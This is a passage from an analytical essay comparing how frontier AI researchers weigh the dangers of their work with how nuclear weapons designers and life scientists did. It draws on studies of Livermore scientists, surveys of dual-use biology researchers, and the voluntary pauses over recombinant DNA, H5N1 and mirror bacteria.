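The engineers described so far either overlooked a harm or were afraid to mention it. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson describes a different group in *Nuclear Rites* (1996), his study of nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Although Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons, he found that the scientists had thought about the ethics of their work and believed it was right. Their politics varied, and many went to church. They argued that nuclear weapons prevent wars by making them too terrible to start. Some considered conventional weapons harder to justify, because armies actually use them.

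Gusterson explains how newcomers acquired this conviction. Many joined for the physics and the equipment, and came to share the laboratory's view over years of secret work among people who held it. Nuclear tests were especially important because they marked a scientist's acceptance into the community, and each one that went as planned strengthened scientists' feeling that the weapons were under human control.

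Bandura would call the belief in deterrence a moral justification, but that label assumes the scientists held the belief to quiet a guilty conscience. If Gusterson is right, they used ordinary moral judgment and reached a conclusion that their critics rejected. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees, who built autonomous weapons, reasoned similarly, appealing to just war theory, which permits violence to protect the innocent.

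The two accounts predict different behaviour. People who have switched off their self-blame should avoid the subject, whereas people with a sincere moral case should be willing to discuss and defend it. By this test, many frontier lab employees resemble Gusterson's scientists, since they debate the danger openly and say that careful people should be the ones to build AI. Neither account fits the translation engineer, who didn't see a moral question in his work, or the insurance engineer, who saw one and acted on it.

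The belief can be sincere and still be false, because a community that recruits people who find the work exciting and surrounds them with approving colleagues will produce sincere believers whether or not the work is justified. The reassurance that Gusterson's scientists took from successful tests has a worrying counterpart in AI. One of Gladstone's authors said that people at the frontier compared their situation to Russian roulette, in which each harmless pull of the trigger encourages the next. If a model causes no disaster, that shows it was safe enough, but it is much weaker evidence about the safety of a more capable one.

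The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a weapons designer could hope that nobody would ever use the weapon, while an AI lab intends its models to be used as widely as possible. The moral case for building them therefore has to rest on their benefits or on the danger of leaving the work to others.

### Remedies

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test at a frontier lab of any method for making staff more willing to take responsibility or speak up. Evidence from elsewhere suggests which methods might work and why some have had disappointing results.

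Companies can name one person as the owner of each risk. This should counter the diffusion of responsibility, since in Darley and Latané's experiment the people who believed they were the only witness to a seizure were the most likely to report it. But those witnesses only had to open a door and tell someone. Widder and Nafus note that people assigned to "own" responsible AI programmes have had limited ability to change anything. In some of the teams they studied, ethics forms went to contractors because nobody else wanted to fill them in. If owners can't delay a release, naming them mainly gives the company someone to blame afterwards. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) wrote that researchers still knew relatively little about the daily experience of AI ethics workers in technology companies.

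A protected channel lets employees report a problem without revealing who they are. The students in Bocchiaro's experiment had one, but fewer than one in ten used it. The experiment had no comparison group without such a channel, so the channel may have increased reporting, but it clearly wasn't enough to get most students to report. Anonymity also doesn't help employees who think a report would change nothing. A quarter of those in the 2003 study thought this about the issues they kept to themselves. A company could address this by telling its staff what each report led to.

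Some employers let people refuse certain work. One respondent in Widder and colleagues' study worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military software projects. Such a rule lets engineers refuse without threatening to resign, but a frontier lab could offer it only for particular projects, not for capabilities work as a whole.

Organizations have tried checklists and impact statements more widely than any other remedy, though some NeurIPS authors effectively opted out. Widder and Nafus think such forms often fail because they assume that an engineer can see and control the whole system. They suggest letting each company in the supply chain add what it learns to a shared document, or having customers ask suppliers harder questions. More radically, they propose giving up general-purpose modules and building each system with the people it will affect. They did not test any of these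 proposals.

A lab could run a useful and fairly inexpensive trial by choosing half of its teams at random, giving one member of each the authority to delay a launch for a week, and counting how many serious problems each half found and fixed before release. The results would matter more if labs stopped releasing their best models. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use. Outsiders could not examine such models, so the public would depend on employees to notice and report dangers.

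## Life scientists and dual-use research as a comparison

Biologists have faced a version of the AI researchers' problem for half a century. In dual-use research, scientists work for good ends but produce results that other people could use to cause serious harm. Groups of biologists have agreed several times to stop dangerous work, at least temporarily. In 2007, US life scientists answered a survey about how likely they thought a biological attack was and what they had changed in their own research. No large survey of AI researchers appears to have measured both perceived risk and changes to research in the same people.

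### Belief and conduct in one survey

The US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) ran the survey from August to October 2007. According to the council's report, *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), they emailed 10,000 of the 24,194 life scientists in the AAAS whose addresses they had. Of those emailed, 1,954 answered at least some questions and 1,570 (about 16%) finished.

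The committee that analysed the answers warned readers not to apply them to US life scientists in general. The National Research Council's *Approach*, the chapter on methods, explains that AAAS had separated names from answers to protect respondents' anonymity, so nobody could check how respondents differed from everyone else. One result suggests a bias. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law restricts, but the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of working life scientists could legally be doing so. Some respondents may have meant work they did before the restrictions, or misunderstood the term. But people who handle dangerous organisms were probably also more willing to answer.

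On average, respondents put the chance of a bioterrorist attack somewhere in the world within five years at 51%, and the chance of one in the United States at 35%. Their average estimate of the chance that dual-use research would help someone carry out an attack in that time was 28%. Some people gave very high numbers on this last question, which pulled the average well above the median of 10%, according to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*. The most common answer to the first two questions was exactly 50%, which people often choose when they have no idea.

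These figures look more alarming than AI Impacts' median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, but they describe much smaller events. Those events would include an attack like the one in 1984, when followers of an Indian guru contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made about 750 people ill.

The survey's most useful question for comparison with AI was whether respondents had changed how they conducted or managed research because they feared someone might use it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered, 260 (15%) had made at least one of nine changes.

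| Change | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
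| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

Three of these changes involve giving up research: dropping a project, not seeking funding for one, and leaving an area. Many people who reported one of these also reported another. The published correlations between the answers imply that 100 to 125 people, or 6% to 7%, had made at least one of the three. The closest figure for AI is the 15% in Vael Gates's follow-up who reported some new action at work, however minor.

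The changes had more to do with how scientists saw their own work than with how likely they thought an attack was. Of those who considered their current research dual-use, 38% had made a change, compared with 11% of those who did not, so most scientists in both groups had changed nothing. The National Academies' *Additional Data and Analysis* shows that the two groups gave almost the same average probability that dual-use research would help an attacker (28% and 25%). Recognizing a danger in one's own project may therefore matter more than thinking the danger is large. The same could be true of AI researchers, who can put the risk of catastrophe at 10% without connecting it to their own work. The evidence is only suggestive, because scientists who have already dropped an experiment out of fear may be more likely to call the rest of their work dual-use.

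The result surprised most of the committee. When asked at a 2008 biosecurity conference in Budapest, 43 of 59 attendees guessed that fewer than ten US life scientists had taken such steps. Journal records had given the same impression. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use dangers, and authors had modified only four because of those dangers. Scientists in the survey made most of their changes long before submitting a paper, so editors could not have seen them.

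Some of the changes were not admirable. Some respondents wrote hostile comments about foreign scientists, and the committee worried that people were ending collaborations because of a colleague's nationality. Other scientists may have made changes to avoid paperwork. In an earlier survey, all 28 respondents had ended at least one project in response to the new select agent rules.

### Self-government and regulation

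The respondents strongly preferred to supervise dual-use research themselves. The table gives the share who supported some of the measures in the survey.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Lead scientists make the first assessment of their own research | 87% |
| Scientific societies have codes of conduct | 82% |
| Scientists formally assure their institution that they are assessing their work | 67% |
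| Journals have policies on dual-use research | 57% |
| Institutions require training | 55% |
| Greater restrictions on access to certain organisms and toxins | 47% |
| Scientists take an oath | 38% |
| More federal oversight | 26% |
| Restrictions on publishing findings | 21% |

Support was highest for measures that leave the decision to scientists. Among those doing dual-use research, 60% disagreed with more federal oversight, compared with 46% of the others. About a quarter of each group supported it, so the difference was that those not doing dual-use research more often had no opinion.

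AI researchers also tend to support review within their profession, including review before publication. The natural language processing specialists Michael and colleagues surveyed were more open to government regulation (41%) than these life scientists, but the questions differed, since the biologists already worked under federal rules and were asked whether they wanted more.

Life scientists seem to support self-government more than they practise it. Two thirds of the respondents did not know whether their own scientific societies had codes covering dual-use research, and some of the societies they named most often had none. A few years later, researchers at a US government institute contacted 400 life science journals. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports that only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had never heard the term but had handled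 such a paper.

### Accepting a duty and neglecting it

Surveys of AI researchers have rarely asked respondents about their own duty, but Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, asked life scientists about theirs. In early 2022 they invited 347 people at a leading US university who alter DNA or RNA in living things, and 183 responded (53%). They analysed 127 responses after removing people who rushed or failed attention checks. They assigned most respondents at random to questions about one of three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material, or the release of information that could help someone cause harm.

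Greene and colleagues found that large majorities of respondents at least slightly agreed that considering the risk in their own work was "unofficially" their responsibility. They also asked how often a typical scientist in the field should consider the risk and how often the respondents did so themselves.

| Risk | Accepted responsibility for considering it | Considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should |
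|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 71% | 7 of 25 |
| Deliberate misuse | 82% | 2 of 31 |
| Release of harmful information | 93% | 8 of 28 |

Four out of five respondents fell short of a standard they had set themselves. The groups are small and all from one university, but the pattern is too strong to be an accident of sampling. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be even higher.

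Most respondents had received formal training on accidents (70%), but few had on misuse (13%) or information risks (7%), and most laboratories never or almost never discussed those two risks in meetings. Only seven respondents thought career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks. When Greene and colleagues asked respondents how much harm their laboratories could do if they were careless, 71 of 91 answered "none" or "a small amount". Most of them may well be right, since nearly all worked with fairly safe organisms. But someone who has never thought about misuse is poorly placed to judge how easily it could happen.

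If AI researchers resemble these scientists, a survey asking whether they feel personally responsible would probably find that most do, but reveal little about their conduct. It would be more useful to ask how often in the past year they had considered the danger of their own project, and what they did about it.

### Why biologists left the problem to others

Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, two British social scientists, heard many of the reasons for this neglect when they discussed dual-use research with biologists. For *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005), they held 25 seminars between October 2004 and May 2005, all but one in the UK. They held them within university departments' regular seminar series, which staff were expected to attend, so their audiences included people who would have ignored a survey on the subject.

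At each seminar they described controversial research and asked whether scientists should have done and published it. Their main example was an Australian experiment that had unexpectedly made a mouse virus far more dangerous. Security specialists had discussed it for years, fearing that someone could do the same to a human virus. It was rare for more than a tenth of an audience to have heard of the experiment. Few participants knew much about the international treaty that bans biological weapons.

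The most common objection to reviewing experiments beforehand was that somebody would do them anyway. Eckard Wimmer's team had built a polio virus from its published genetic sequence, and one participant said that "if Wimmer hadn't done it someone else would have done it". Another compared stopping such research to stopping the sunrise. Dando and Rappert thought many participants saw themselves as "very small cogs in a large impersonal system".

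Participants also said that results would get out whether or not anyone published them, that scientists who didn't publish would lose their funding, and that no committee could judge objectively which research was dangerous. Some thought responsible institutions such as universities were the wrong place to look for a threat. Others thought terrorists would use simpler methods.

The biologists gave many of the same reasons AI researchers give, but without owning shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Money may still make an AI researcher more willing to accept such reasons, but people can evidently find them convincing without a large financial stake.

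Some of the reasons conflict. Participants claimed both that dangerous results will inevitably spread and that publishing them is harmless because other laboratories would struggle to repeat them. Dando and Rappert used each claim to question the other. They also questioned whether research was inevitable, pointing out that governments had chosen to spend heavily on defence against biological weapons and little on many tropical diseases. Putting this argument on a slide tended to end the discussion. They had more success raising it when participants themselves mentioned funding.

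In 2005 and 2006 they held 25 more seminars in the Netherlands, South Africa, the United States and Finland, which Rappert, Chevrier and Dando describe in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*. The US audiences knew much more about biological weapons and biosecurity policy, partly because nearly all their institutions received money for biodefence. They still gave broadly the same answers as the British audiences. Opinion in South Africa was more divided, with two of the seven audiences strongly in favour of new controls and three strongly against.

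The audience at one British seminar was mostly first-year biology students. Contrary to the usual pattern, they tended to favour limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and regulating the rest. Perhaps scientists learn during their training to see such limits as naive, or perhaps the students had no careers to protect yet. One seminar isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but it would be worth comparing new AI researchers with senior ones.

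Awareness of dual-use risks seems to have stayed low for years. In a note published by the World Federation for Culture Collections, Dando writes that his seminars with Rappert eventually reached more than 2,500 people in 13 countries, who with few exceptions had hardly thought about the issue. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) cites similar findings from countries including Australia, Kenya and Ukraine. More than 40 Swiss life scientists took part in the discussions behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018). Most thought researchers had a responsibility to society beyond what the law required, but few routinely considered misuse, and participants were sceptical even of a voluntary code of conduct.

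### Three times biologists stopped

Most biologists think little about these dangers, but some have agreed to stop work because of them. The best-known case concerns recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

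In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the hazards better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as the feared accidents did not happen.

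The second pause came after the disputed experiments had been done. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic. A US advisory board first recommended publishing the results without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

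The pause lasted about a year, but the board reconsidered and both papers appeared in full before it ended. Researchers in countries that had settled their rules resumed work in early 2013. The US government stopped funding some similar research from 2014 to 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials wrote a new policy. The scientists' voluntary pause therefore settled very little, and governments took over the decision.

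The third case is mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many biological molecules can take a left- or right-handed form, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize such a bacterium, which could then spread with little to stop it. They recommended that nobody try to create one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe.

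Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks. Of the three cases, hers is closest to what critics ask of AI researchers, because she abandoned her own goal before anyone had achieved it.

Others have since taken up the warning, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass, another of the 38, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But Ireland (2026) adds in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that preventing it is proving difficult. Mirror-image molecules could make better medicines, so scientists have to decide which steps towards a whole organism to allow. Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, but Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously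 Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of the scientists who fear it are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

### Why it was easier for biologists

Several differences between the fields could explain why biologists have stopped particular experiments while AI researchers have mostly asked governments for help.

| Feature | The three biology cases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
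| Main source of money | Governments and charities, through grants | Investors, customers and parent companies |
| Outside checks on experiments | Biosafety committees and funders' rules, mostly introduced after 1975 | Mainly the labs' own safety staff and policies |
| Commercial stakes | Small at the time of each pause | The labs' main business |
| People who had to agree | Dozens to a few hundred specialists | Thousands of employees at competing companies |
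| Work to stop | A particular kind of experiment | Gradual improvement with no agreed limit |
| Rivals | Mostly other scientists seeking credit | Companies and countries seeking a lasting lead |

Grants give funders a simple way to enforce a pause. After 1976, a university that ignored the guidelines on recombinant DNA risked losing its NIH money. No agency has comparable power over a frontier lab funded by investment and sales. But public funders restrain research only when they want to. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, the US government spent billions on biodefence, including the kinds of work most likely to raise dual-use concerns. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) points out that reviewers nevertheless found very few experiments worrying, and kept citing the same ones.

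US institutions set up biosafety committees as a result of the 1974 pause, so the committees can't explain it. They may have made later restraint easier by getting biologists used to asking permission. However, they deal mainly with accidents, and the scientists in Greene and colleagues' survey had thought much less about misuse.

Commercial pressure is a more convincing explanation. Genentech, the first major company based on recombinant DNA, was founded only in 1976, and no one was close to selling a mirror bacterium in 2024. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists in the recombinant DNA debate had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies.

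Working for a company doesn't rule out restraint, though. In the 2007 survey, 19% of life scientists in industry had changed their research over fears of misuse, compared with 12% of academics. This was probably because more of the industry scientists did dual-use research (26% against 13%). Applying the survey's overall rates for scientists with and without dual-use research to each sector's mix gives shares of about 18% and 14%. Probably few of the industry scientists worked for a company whose whole business depended on the research they feared, as capabilities researchers at a frontier lab do.

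Small groups can also reach an agreement and notice who breaks it. The 39 flu researchers included the leaders of the main laboratories doing the disputed work. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted about 35 times as many signatures, but apart from a few executives, its signatories did not control the AI labs' budgets.

Each group of biologists could also name the work it was stopping, which helped. A scientist knows whether she is trying to build a mirror bacterium, and so do her colleagues. AI capabilities work rarely has so clear a boundary. The nearest equivalent may be letting a system design its own successor without human direction. But labs can automate their research gradually, so they would have to agree on a measurable limit before anyone could refuse to cross it.

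Rivalry is another difference, though a less clear one than it seems. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme and tried to exploit the new genetic methods while Western scientists were being careful. Berg and his colleagues did not know they had this dangerous rival. If they had, some would surely have argued, as AI researchers do now, that stopping would leave the field to the least careful people. None of the three cases shows that scientists will stop when they believe a rival is about to overtake them.

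The three cases can't show which difference matters most, because they are alike in nearly every respect. They are also all cases where biologists stopped. A fair test would include all the experiments that worried someone but went ahead anyway, and nobody has a complete list of those.

### How much biologists gave up

A sceptic could say that biologists gave up very little. The recombinant DNA pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The Asilomar meeting focused on accidents and left biological weapons off its agenda. The flu researchers stopped after they had their results, and they defended the research in their announcement as important for public health. Mirror life was at least a decade away, so most of the 38 signatories had no experiment to cancel.

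Self-interest was clearly involved as well, since scientists who restrained themselves could hope to avoid having politicians impose restrictions. One respondent to the 2007 survey warned that if scientists didn't regulate themselves and something went wrong, "the government is going to forcibly do it". At Asilomar, lawyers reminded participants that they could be sued if an experiment hurt someone, which helped persuade reluctant scientists to accept precautions. The rules that followed also let the field grow quickly with public support.

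Even so, the restraint had value. Competitors could have used those seven months to get ahead, and the letter's signatories had no power to stop them. A selfish motive can also be useful, because it gives people who don't share the fear a reason to cooperate. Frontier labs have a similar incentive to prevent an accident that would bring harsh regulation. Adamala's decision is harder to attribute to self-interest, since nobody had threatened to regulate her work. The same is true of the scientists who privately dropped projects and reported this only in an anonymous survey.

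The objection does limit the comparison in another way, because no group of biologists has ever agreed to stop making biology more powerful. Biologists gave up particular experiments and carried on with the rest of their research, much as Google employees refused to help analyse drone footage but kept improving the company's AI. People who ask AI researchers to stop capabilities work altogether are asking for more than biologists have ever given up. A closer equivalent would be for the labs to rule out one dangerous kind of training and continue with everything else. Researchers could agree to that without giving up their profession, although it would protect people only if they ruled out the right kind.
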